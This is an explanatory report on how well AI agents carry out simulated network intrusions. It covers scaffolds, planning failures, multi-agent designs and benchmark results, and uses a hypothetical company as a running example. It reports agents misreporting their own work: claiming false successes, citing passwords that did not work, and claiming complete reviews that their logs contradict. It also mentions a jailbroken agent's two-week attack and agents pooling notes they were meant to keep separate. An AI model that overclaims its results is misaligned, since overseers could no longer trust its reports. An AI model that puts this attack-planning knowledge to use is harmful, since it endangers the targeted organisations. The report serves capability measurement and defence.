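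A second model is not necessarily a better judge of whether an agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that AI judges were swayed by confident closing messages on one benchmark and by long, complicated series of actions on the other. False successes often have these features, so a sound test has to examine the target rather than the agent's account of it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude was supposed to test stolen passwords itself, but it still reported some that did not work.

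Many of an agent's claims can't be checked quickly. Suppose the agent copies a file named "payroll" from Marlow and reports that it has met the objective. A program can confirm that the file arrived and opens, but it can't easily determine whether the salaries are current or were made up years ago to test new software. It would have to search everything Marlow has published to determine whether a document is already public. Whether a flaw matters depends on what the attacker wants and on how Marlow uses the affected machine.

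The scaffold's log can only partly verify an agent's claim to have searched everywhere. It records which files and machines the agent opened, so it would expose many of the incomplete reviews in the overclaiming study, where some agents claimed complete reviews that their own records contradicted. But it can't show whether the agent understood what it read or would have recognised a weakness on the machines it visited.

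Automatic validation can remove false claims, but it lets through true claims whose importance the agent has misjudged. It also cannot find weaknesses that the agent missed, because it checks only the agent's reports.

### False findings with current models

By late 2026, factual errors had become fairly rare where a scaffold tested the claims. In October, dos Santos reported results for nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, in a scaffold called NeuroSploit. It accepts a finding only if raw tool output supports it, and counts a cracked password only after a successful login. A different model then reviews each finding. With these checks, 90–97% of findings were correct. Without the scaffold, three Claude models produced about 3.2 times as many false findings. NeuroSploit is dos Santos's own tool, and each model had only three runs. The target was a practice network full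 of planted flaws, so the share of correct findings would probably be lower on a well-kept network.

A much larger set of checked findings comes from a related task, searching source code for flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals from its search of open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. More than 31,000 had not been reviewed this way, and Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits the programme's pace.

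*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, had argued that nobody could judge the model's showcased successes without knowing the false-alarm rate of its unfiltered output. Anthropic's totals provide some of that information, but they are not a random sample, because the programme prioritises the candidates that look most serious.

The 94.2% also measures only whether a flaw exists. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws the developers do not intend to fix. Reviewers agree with the model's severity ratings much less often. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of them as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

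The developers who maintain the software are even stricter. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same findings. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also questions what share of the findings are real flaws, because Anthropic's public ledger then listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic withdraws entries for several reasons, including edits to their details.

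The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, saw an even wider gap between real problems and important ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with reproducers (files or programs that trigger the reported problem). *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post by the project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, gives their initial verdicts. Five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

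Although 91% of the reports described a real problem, only 11% described a vulnerability. Part of the difference is because curl has been raising its threshold for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The maintainers needed days to sort the reports, even with reproducers. An attacker whose agent had the same record would get about seven ordinary bugs for every vulnerability, and could not tell them apart just by reproducing each problem.

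## How agents plan, keep track of an operation and divide the work

An agent can report everything accurately and still fail because it chose the wrong actions. At Marlow Freight, it might have a working password for the file server but spend the rest of the run searching the booking website. Planning an intrusion means choosing the next subgoal, remembering what earlier steps produced, judging whether a path is worth more effort, and abandoning dead ends.

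Planning an operation, keeping track of it and dividing the work span all of its steps. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a way to score the difficulty of simulated attacks, therefore rates technical skills for each step but planning only once for the whole operation.

### Four ways to lose the thread

An agent on Marlow's web server could rescan the network, look for flaws in a printer or read thousands of files, but few of these actions lead towards the payroll data. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) compared the logs of AI attacks on practice networks with reference solutions. Even with the best existing scaffold, 47–90% of the agents' actions were irrelevant to the objective, depending on the model and the network.

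An agent that makes good choices can still forget what it has learned. For example, it may find the file server password on turn 20 but have lost it by turn 90, when it needs it. It then has to search the web server again, or it may try a different password and conclude that it can't access the file server. Forgetting also leads to repeated work. In one of Singer and colleagues' runs, an agent using Claude Haiku 3.5 infected all 15 public web servers twice, which wasted 35 minutes.

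Judging a path is harder because failure often gives little information. Suppose the agent copies an administrator's scrambled password from the file server and tries to guess it. The agent estimates a 50% chance that the password can be guessed at all and, if it can, a 20% chance that each batch of guesses succeeds. The first batch therefore has a 10% chance of success. This falls to about 5% after five failed batches and about 2% after ten, because each failure makes it more likely that the password can't be guessed. An agent that doesn't keep count of its failures will still give the eleventh batch a 10% chance.

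*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which PentestGPT, an older scaffold, made 47 failed attempts to crack a password on a practice machine. It never went back to examine the scrambled text, whose format pointed to a much easier way in. *MazeRunner* (2026) lists the opposite mistake, "premature abandonment", as a separate kind of failure, in which the agent finds a workable path and then stops or switches to another.

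To back out of a dead end, the agent has to work out which decision to undo. If Marlow's payroll database refuses every connection, the password may be wrong, or the agent may be connecting from a machine that the database never accepts. In the second case, an agent that keeps trying different passwords will use up its token budget without getting in. The agent also needs to remember the alternatives it set aside, so poor memory makes backtracking worse.

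### Missing skills and failures of planning

To find out how often failures come from poor planning, Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five existing scaffolds, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Two researchers classified the failures separately and then resolved their disagreements. They attributed a failure to missing skills or tools if the agent described the right approach but could not carry it out. If the agent had already used the necessary tools successfully and still failed, they attributed the failure to planning.

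| Kind of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Missing skills or tools** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or gap in knowledge | 16% |
| **Planning** | **58%** |
| Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
| Committed too early to one path | 16% |
| Kept exploring without acting on the results | 12% |
| Completed stages but could not join them into a chain | 12% |

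Better tools fixed a larger share of failures on short tasks than on long ones. On web security puzzles that usually take one to three steps, they fixed 68% of failures. On a practice network where an attack takes five to ten steps across several machines, 79% of failures remained. Missing skills may also hide planning failures, since an agent that cannot get past Marlow's booking site never reaches the later steps where its planning could fail.

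Deng and colleagues then built their own scaffold, PentestGPT v2, and added its parts one at a time to an agent running GPT-5.2.

| Scaffold | Web puzzles solved (of 104) | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | Machines taken over on one network (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty estimates and a search tree as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
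| With external memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools helped most on the puzzles and not at all on the network, as the classification predicts. But the network has only five machines, and the only evidence that planning and memory helped there is one extra machine for each.

The researchers argue that better models alone will not remove planning failures, but their data show that better models remove the need for many other scaffold features. The five older scaffolds solved 27–39% of the web puzzles with GPT-4o and 40–49% with GPT-5, so the choice of scaffold mattered less with GPT-5. Planning has probably improved with the models too, since models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed AISI's 32-step attack chain later in 2026.

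Other models still clearly show the gap between skill and planning. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved three demanding single tasks but none of the company's long scenarios. It often completed an early stage but then failed to build on it.

### Estimating when to give up

PentestGPT v2 keeps a tree of possible attack paths outside the model and gives each branch a difficulty score:

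difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, rescaled so that the branch with the fewest steps left gets 0 and the one with the most gets 1. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for something like a password that has worked. C is the share of the context window (the text a model can read at once) already used. S is the branch's success rate so far, smoothed so that one or two results do not make it extreme.

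The agent attacks if a branch scores below 0.3 and gathers more information if it scores above 0.6. For scores in between, the model decides which to do. The agent drops a branch that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts. H uses relative lengths because the model was bad at counting the remaining steps but fairly good at ranking branches. In a pilot with GPT-4o, the model's estimates were off by about four steps on average, but their rank correlation with the true step counts was 0.71.

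Suppose the agent at Marlow has failed eight times to guess the administrator's password, has only weak evidence that guessing will work (E = 0.3), and has filled 60% of its context window. With smoothing, S is about 0.1. If the model rates this branch as the longest, the score is 0.81 and the agent drops it, but if the model rates it as the shortest, the score is 0.51 and the agent may carry on.

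The branch that the model considers shortest can never score above 0.7, so this rule cannot remove it, however often it fails. Password guessing is a likely example because it always seems one step from success. The scaffold partly corrects for this by also lowering a separate estimate of the branch's promise after each failure, which makes other branches more attractive.

On the 13 practice machines, PentestGPT v2 gave up on a path after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT. It successfully switched paths 2.6 times per machine, compared with 0.4 for the original. But an agent that gives up sooner will sometimes abandon the right path. The one machine that PentestGPT v2 could not take over used an undocumented communication protocol. The agent identified the right service but abandoned that path after three failures, because it could not distinguish a new kind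 of problem from an impossible one.

While tuning the scaffold with GPT-4o, Deng and colleagues measured the trade-off between giving up on a branch too early and persisting too long. At the least patient setting, the agent wrongly dropped 8.4% of branches and wasted 2.1 attempts on impossible ones. At the most patient setting, it wrongly dropped 1.2% and wasted 6.9 attempts. A human tester faces the same trade-off but can draw on experience of similar systems.

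### Why a long context is not a usable record

An intrusion produces a great deal of text, most of it useless. A scaffold could keep all of it, since some models can now read a million tokens or more at once, but Singer and colleagues think such clutter probably made it harder for agents to keep track of a plan. In one of their runs, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 ran 108 commands and built up a record of 54,000 tokens, well within the model's limit. The output of one command was more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

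To test the effect of clutter, Deng and colleagues gave three models 50 tasks, such as finding a particular password in tool output and using it, and added varying amounts of realistic material from earlier attacks. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the context window was 40% full, then fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80%. Beyond 40%, the most common error was ignoring relevant information from earlier in the record. The models dated from 2024, so these thresholds may not apply to current ones.

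Even an agent with perfect recall would have to work out the current state of the operation from a record of past events. At Marlow, the record might show that a password opened the file server on turn 12 and that the server rejected it on turn 60. The agent has to work out whether someone changed the password, the server was busy or the second attempt used the wrong account. The record also doesn't list what the agent has not yet tried.

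Scaffolds often keep a record outside the context window. The simplest kind is a database of machines, accounts, passwords and known flaws. Before each step, the scaffold looks up the relevant entries and gives the model only those. A file server password found on turn 20 is then still available on turn 90, without the 70 turns of unrelated output in between. However, incorrect entries also remain available. If the database links the password to the wrong machine, every later step that uses that entry will start from the mistake.

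An attack graph adds the connections between facts. Each point on the graph is a position the attacker might reach, such as control of Marlow's file server, and each link is an action with its preconditions. The agent can use the graph to find routes to the payroll database and see which preconditions are still unmet on each. A graph also helps with backtracking. When PentestGPT v2 finds a new password, it returns to branches it dropped because it lacked one. But a graph only includes what the agent has discovered, so the best route may be missing.

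A summary is less likely to present a guess as a fact if it records the status of each claim. When PentestGPT v2 leaves a branch, its summary records what it found, whether the branch is still open, how difficult it looked and what to try next.

Deng and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current models could not run campaigns lasting several weeks, partly because the researchers' own memory system did not carry over between sessions. A case from November suggests that agents have since come closer to doing so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that ran on DeepSeek Flash for more than two weeks. The security firm Malbear Labs found transcripts of over 70 sessions, along with the agent's reports.

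The operator checked in from time to time, often with messages as short as "Go on", but also chose a part of the network to target and followed up on the agent's list of flaws. So the operator may have helped the agent keep track of the operation. The agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but Malbear's account includes no confirmation from any victim.

### Incalmo: planning in larger steps

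Singer and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, responded to these failures by giving the model less to do. In their system, Incalmo, the model plans with five actions instead of writing individual commands. It can scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out.

Conventional programs, which the researchers call task agents, carry out each action. If the model decides to move from Marlow's web server to the file server, a task agent looks for a suitable known flaw or password, uses it and reports the result. Three other services support the planner and task agents. One keeps a database of the network, another works out possible attack paths from it, and a third maintains control of the machines the system has taken over.

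The researchers tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner. They ran it five times on each network, for up to 75 minutes per run. Incalmo reached at least one important machine or dataset on 37 networks, compared with three for the best existing scaffold using the same model. It succeeded in all five runs on 28 networks. Successful attacks took 12–54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

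This was a generous definition of success. Incalmo obtained all the important assets on only nine networks, even when the researchers combined the results of all five runs. In some runs, the planner found one asset and stopped, although the attack graph would have shown further paths. On the three networks where Incalmo failed, it needed to scan once from outside and again from inside. The planner did not seem to account for the same scan giving different results from a different place. At Marlow, it would scan from the internet, miss the payroll database and never scan for it from the file server.

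To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed them and repeated the tests on ten networks with ten models. When the models had to plan with 19 smaller actions instead of the five large ones, none succeeded on any network. When the planner could not consult the database and the attack graph, each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks. The size of the planning steps therefore mattered more than the planner's access to these records, which the task agents still used.

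In another test, the researchers replaced Incalmo's task agents, which are conventional programs, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 on three networks. The system failed on every network when they replaced all five agents, but succeeded on all three when they replaced only the agent for moving between machines. Much of Incalmo's success therefore came from expert knowledge built into its components, which draw on a library of exploits for known flaws. The researchers also built the test networks, which had no defenders.

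Newer models may need less help of this kind. GPT-6 Astra averaged a perfect score on single-skill network challenges in September 2026, which suggests that the best models can now carry out many individual steps themselves. Weaker or cheaper models would still benefit, and at least one real attacker has used a similar design. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes instructions for an agent in which a model plans the attack and fixed modules do the scanning and exploitation. Symantec captured the instructions with a decoy AI service that did not run the attacker's tools, so they do not show how well the design works.

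### When several agents help

A scaffold can also use several agents for one operation. A central planner may give jobs to helpers and collect their results. Independent copies may each attempt the whole task, and the scaffold then picks the best result. Or the agents may work as a team, sharing messages or notes.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these arrangements with a single agent on six sets of tasks, none devoted to hacking. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and groups the same total computing budget. On average, the groups did about as well as single agents, but the results varied very widely.

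In financial analysis, a central planner with helpers scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, because one helper could study company filings while another read the news. In a crafting game where each step depends on the last, every kind of group scored 39–70% lower than a single agent. A single agent could finish one such task in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and making the item. A group gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up budget that a single agent would have spent on the task.

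An intrusion contains both kinds of work. Helpers can easily divide the job of checking Marlow's staff laptops for the same flaw, but not the job of getting from the web server's password to the file server and then to an administrator's account. On command-line tasks, the closest of the six to hacking, independent copies scored 1.7% higher than a single agent, and a central planner scored 19.2% lower. Each result came from only 20 tasks per model.

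Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks. If this holds for hacking, groups of agents will become less useful as individual models improve. However, the statistical model behind this threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to.

In the study's best-known figures, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 under a central planner. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks the groups failed. Groups failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the groups, the error factor had no statistically significant link with performance.

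David and Gervais (2026) later tested similar arrangements on hacking in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*. They ran 600 trials on 20 small programs, each with one planted flaw, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2. They counted a success only when a conventional program confirmed the flaw.

| Arrangement | Confirmed successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
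| Single agent | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three independent copies | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Central planner | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Central planner with a second branch | 51.7% | $0.155 |

Independent copies performed best in David and Gervais's study, although they had done badly in most of Kim and colleagues' tests. The difference is probably due to how each study combined the copies' results. Kim and colleagues joined the answers without checking them, so wrong answers stayed in, while David and Gervais kept the copy with a confirmed success. Extra attempts are useful when a program can check which one worked.

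The central planner's helper tested only the planner's first guess about the flaw, while a single agent worked down its own list until a guess succeeded. The planner's low score is therefore stronger evidence against committing early to one guess than against central planning in general. Incalmo's planner avoids this problem because it receives the result of each action before choosing the next.

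At least one of the three copies succeeded 64.2% of the time, well below the 88% expected if each had an independent 50.8% chance. As with repeated runs, the copies tended to fail on the same targets. They cost about three times as much as a single agent, and each additional success cost about 47 cents, eight times the single agent's average.

David and Gervais did not test a single agent with three times the budget. They cite a 2026 study of tasks outside security, by Tran and Kiela, in which some of the apparent gains from groups disappeared once single agents could use as much text for reasoning. Comparisons without such controls can mislead. In *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), the team of agents ran its own commands, while a person typed the single agent's commands and copied back the results. Both had the same time limit, so the typing may have disadvantaged the single agent.

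When agents share messages, they can all use what one of them discovers. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* describes agents that were supposed to work independently during an OpenAI test in 2026 but pooled their discoveries through shared notes. Mistakes can spread the same way. If one agent at Marlow wrongly notes that the payroll section is unreachable, the others may stop looking for a way to reach it.

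Using stronger models may not be enough to correct this. *Position* (2026), a paper on how groups of AI agents interact, reports that in a test that did not involve hacking, large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected very few errors, while smaller ones remained more independent. It suggests that stronger models write more persuasive explanations, so other agents are more likely to defer to them.

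### XBOW's objection

Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, disputes the International AI Safety Report's February 2026 claim. He accepts that single general-purpose agents have the limits it described but argues that specialised systems do not. Ziegler works for XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests and so benefits from this conclusion.

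XBOW's system uses thousands of short-lived agents, each with a narrow objective. A long-running coordinator assigns the work, and conventional programs test the results. Ziegler writes that because each agent starts fresh, it has no long history to confuse it and no earlier errors to build on. If one agent gets stuck on step 4 of a 20-step attack, another may find a different way.

XBOW has reported more than 1,060 flaws in real products through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to submit them. People reviewed the reports only for compliance. In one case, XBOW completed a 48-step chain that turned a minor flaw into a way to read a file on the server. But Ziegler gives no failure rate for chains of this length. He also acknowledges that XBOW works within an agreed scope and does not carry out whole intrusions, which run from first access to moving between machines and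 stealing data.

His claim of no false positives also needs qualification. XBOW now describes automatic confirmation only for the kinds of finding that are generally available, and it labels the other kinds as previews.

The design suits work that divides easily. Marlow's booking site might have hundreds of pages, and a fresh agent can test each one without knowing what happened on the others. Starting fresh also protects against early commitment, since a new agent isn't already following a failed plan.

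Assigning a fresh agent to each step does not remove the dependence between steps. If a chain has 32 steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds 19% of the time, even with a fresh agent at every step. If three agents attempt each step and a program reliably recognises success, the figure rises to 99.6%. This gain comes from the retries and the checking, so a single long-running agent could gain as much from them if its earlier failures did not affect its later attempts.

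That calculation also assumes that the three agents fail independently. If every agent fails at the same 2% of steps, the chain can succeed at most 52% of the time, however many agents try. This matters because David and Gervais's three copies often failed on the same targets.

The agents also need to pass on what they have learned. Suppose one agent finds the file server password on Marlow's web server and then shuts down. Its replacement needs the password, the matching account name, the machine they unlock and a list of what has already failed. The coordinator has to store all this and choose what to pass on. If it records the wrong machine, it will keep sending new agents there, and none of them will have seen the original output that would reveal the mistake. XBOW's checks can catch errors that a program can test, but a poor route may produce findings that are all true and still don't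 advance the attack.

Criminals have also automated work that is easy to divide. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system of several agents that Google's researchers found on an exposed server. The system compares popular web software before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it with no person involved. An attacker can repeat this short sequence against many websites without carrying any knowledge from one victim to the next.

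Researchers have largely not tested whether groups of short-lived agents can complete a long intrusion, in which each step depends on earlier ones, more reliably than one agent with the same budget. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, could help settle the question, but Irregular lists coordination between agents among the things it does not yet fully cover.

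## How far agents get on simulated networks

Most of the planning failures described so far come from agents running models from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, AISI and Irregular tested newer models on whole networks and real products. On AISI's networks, the best agents went from completing part of an attack chain to taking over the target in every run, so a result from April doesn't reliably predict how a model released in September will perform.

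### Short puzzles in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a contest between AI agents and people. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges, matching 403 human teams. The human teams did far better on the final challenges, which needed several steps.

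By 2026, Claude Code could solve every puzzle in RAND's comparison, including those that nearly all the volunteers had failed to solve. Sperisen and colleagues report that chatbots had given the volunteers no statistically significant advantage, whereas the agent succeeded with instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Someone using a chatbot has to relay information between it and the target, but an agent runs commands and reads the results itself.

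The researchers infer that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems already, or will be able to very soon. The puzzles are only indirect evidence, because whoever writes a puzzle has already picked a target with a flaw in it. An attacker looking at Marlow Freight first has to discover that the booking site is worth attacking. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that testing only attacks leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

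### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. In the results AISI published in April 2026, each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished all 32. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish all 32, which it did in three of its ten runs.

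AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished six of ten runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. The table also includes results from two other AISI ranges, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
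| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
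| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more runs about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version had improved, because that version completed a range no model had completed before.

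The April figures also give a rough idea of where the runs on The Last Ones stopped. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in all. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps each. Under the compounding formula, a 30% success rate over 32 steps corresponds to 96.3% accuracy per step, and unfinished runs would average only about 12 steps. Either the later stages were harder than the earlier ones, or some runs used up their tokens while still advancing.

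Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the seven-step range, Cooling Tower, half as often as the 32-step range, The Last Ones. By the compounding formula, its success rates correspond to about 84% per step on Cooling Tower and 98.4% on The Last Ones. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's difficulty. One step in a short chain can stop most runs, and the evaluators decide how much work counts as a single step.

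### What a larger token budget buys

On The Last Ones, models kept completing more steps as they used more tokens, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to get further with a larger budget. An attacker who spent more on the same model might therefore exceed the average of 22 steps.

Extra tokens let an agent retry a failed step, read output it had skipped, or return to a path it had set aside, but they help only if the agent notices that something has gone wrong. The older agent that failed 47 times to crack one password could have used extra tokens to make more of the same attempts. AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from higher token limits, possibly because they are better at noticing errors.

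Results on AISI's shorter tasks show that a low token limit can make a model look less capable than it is. These tasks test separate skills, such as exploiting a website, and AISI limits each one to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Six of the tasks would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. Under the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Once AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

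In a later post, AISI reports that raising such limits changes how capable agents appear, which tasks they can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. If a new model benefits more from a high limit than an old one does, a test with a low limit will understate the progress between them.

An attacker with a fixed budget can pay for one long run or several shorter ones. Two independent runs, each with a 30% chance of success, would give a 51% chance of at least one success. A single run with twice the tokens would keep everything the agent had found in the first half, including any false belief that was holding it up. AISI has not published a comparison of the two, and the better choice probably depends on why runs stall. A longer run is better if the agent is slow, but starting again may cost less if the agent has misread something and gone in the wrong direction.

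### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. A model solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

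At Marlow, a single directory server held every account, so whoever controlled it controlled the company's network. Zero Energy had separate directories for the corporate, management and research parts of its network, and an administrator's account in one did not automatically open the others. According to Help Net Security, administrators also did sensitive work from a dedicated machine, which makes their passwords less likely to end up on ordinary computers. The network also signed or encrypted internal traffic, which makes it harder for an intruder to alter or read messages.

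The agents started on a machine connected to the network, without any login details. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section and prove it by obtaining the scrambled password of the section's main administrator account. They had no internet access, so they could not look up known flaws or download tools.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's other run.

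| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50; this is the "just over five hours" reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. At the median run's average price per token, AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens for short tasks would cost about $6, and the 100 million tokens allowed on The Last Ones would cost about $230. Few attackers would abandon a valuable network to save the difference.

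On a range with a planted route, an agent can succeed by checking for every common weakness until it finds the one the designers put there. Zero Energy had no planted route. The agents formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, none of the institute's earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour.

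The jump from no successes to an unbroken run of them suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on this network because it lacked a necessary ability, not because small errors accumulated. The range probably contained at least one problem that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve at all and the newer models could solve reliably. If random slips were the main problem, GPT-5.6 Sol would occasionally have succeeded, and somewhat better models would still have failed sometimes.

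### How realistic Zero Energy was

The most important flaw in the test was the router error, which let the agents disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. AISI had meant them to break into machines on the outer edge first, but the error let them reach protected internal services directly, although they still had no password. The agents skipped part of the intended attack chain, so the results do not show how they would have handled it.

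Real networks also contain misconfigured routers, and finding them is part of an attacker's work. But AISI wanted to learn whether the models could get in from the edge of a well-isolated network, and it could not tell from this test. Mathur reports that the next version will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

AISI had also switched off a set of Windows protections, which did not work well with the software that simulated the network. The set includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in a separate, protected part of a machine's memory. Turning these protections off may have helped the agents, because their whole objective was to obtain a login secret. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so a company that patches promptly would have closed some flaws that were still open on the range.

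Zero Energy also differed from most companies in ways that didn't clearly make it easier or harder to attack. It was small and ran entirely on its own premises, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to check who is logging in. It had no real users who might fall for a deceptive email or leave passwords in shared folders. It had none of the forgotten old machines that intruders often find useful. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said it may be more secure than many working company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

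The goal was also narrow. The agent had to obtain the right scrambled password, which a program can check immediately. A spy would then have to find the valuable research, decide which files mattered and copy them out. Agents make errors of judgement in those steps that a login test would not detect.

AISI calls its findings a "floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than they did in the test. A better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the results. That is a reasonable view of the models' abilities, but it does not make 100% the minimum success rate against real companies. The two Astra models might do better on the same range and still fail on a network that staff are monitoring.

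### Irregular's scenarios and real products

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a wider variety of targets. Its benchmark, CyScenarioBench, consists of multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. For each scenario, Irregular works out which decisions the attackers faced, arranges the possible steps in a branching diagram with the conditions for each, and builds a new network to match. It keeps the scenarios private so models cannot have learned the answers in training.

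In some scenarios, an agent may have to extract a password from a meeting recording or deceive simulated employees, some of whom are more alert than others. The environments also include monitoring tools that respond to what the attacker does. Irregular records several kinds of error, including choosing the wrong branch, planning into a dead end and acting as though something impossible had happened. At Marlow, an agent would make the last error if it tried to use the administrator's account before taking it over.

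| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten long scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. It never solved the tenth, and its average success rate on the other nine was about 66%, much lower than its perfect record on Zero Energy. The simulated employees, the monitoring tools or the greater variety could account for the difference. Irregular acknowledges that its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse, which makes it hard to know what went wrong in the failed runs.

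In FrontierCyber, the agent receives a current, off-the-shelf software or hardware product with no planted flaws, and an objective that the testers can verify. Some challenges require the agent to find a previously unknown vulnerability, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic setup. At Marlow, this would mean finding a way into the booking software, a step that AISI's ranges leave out.

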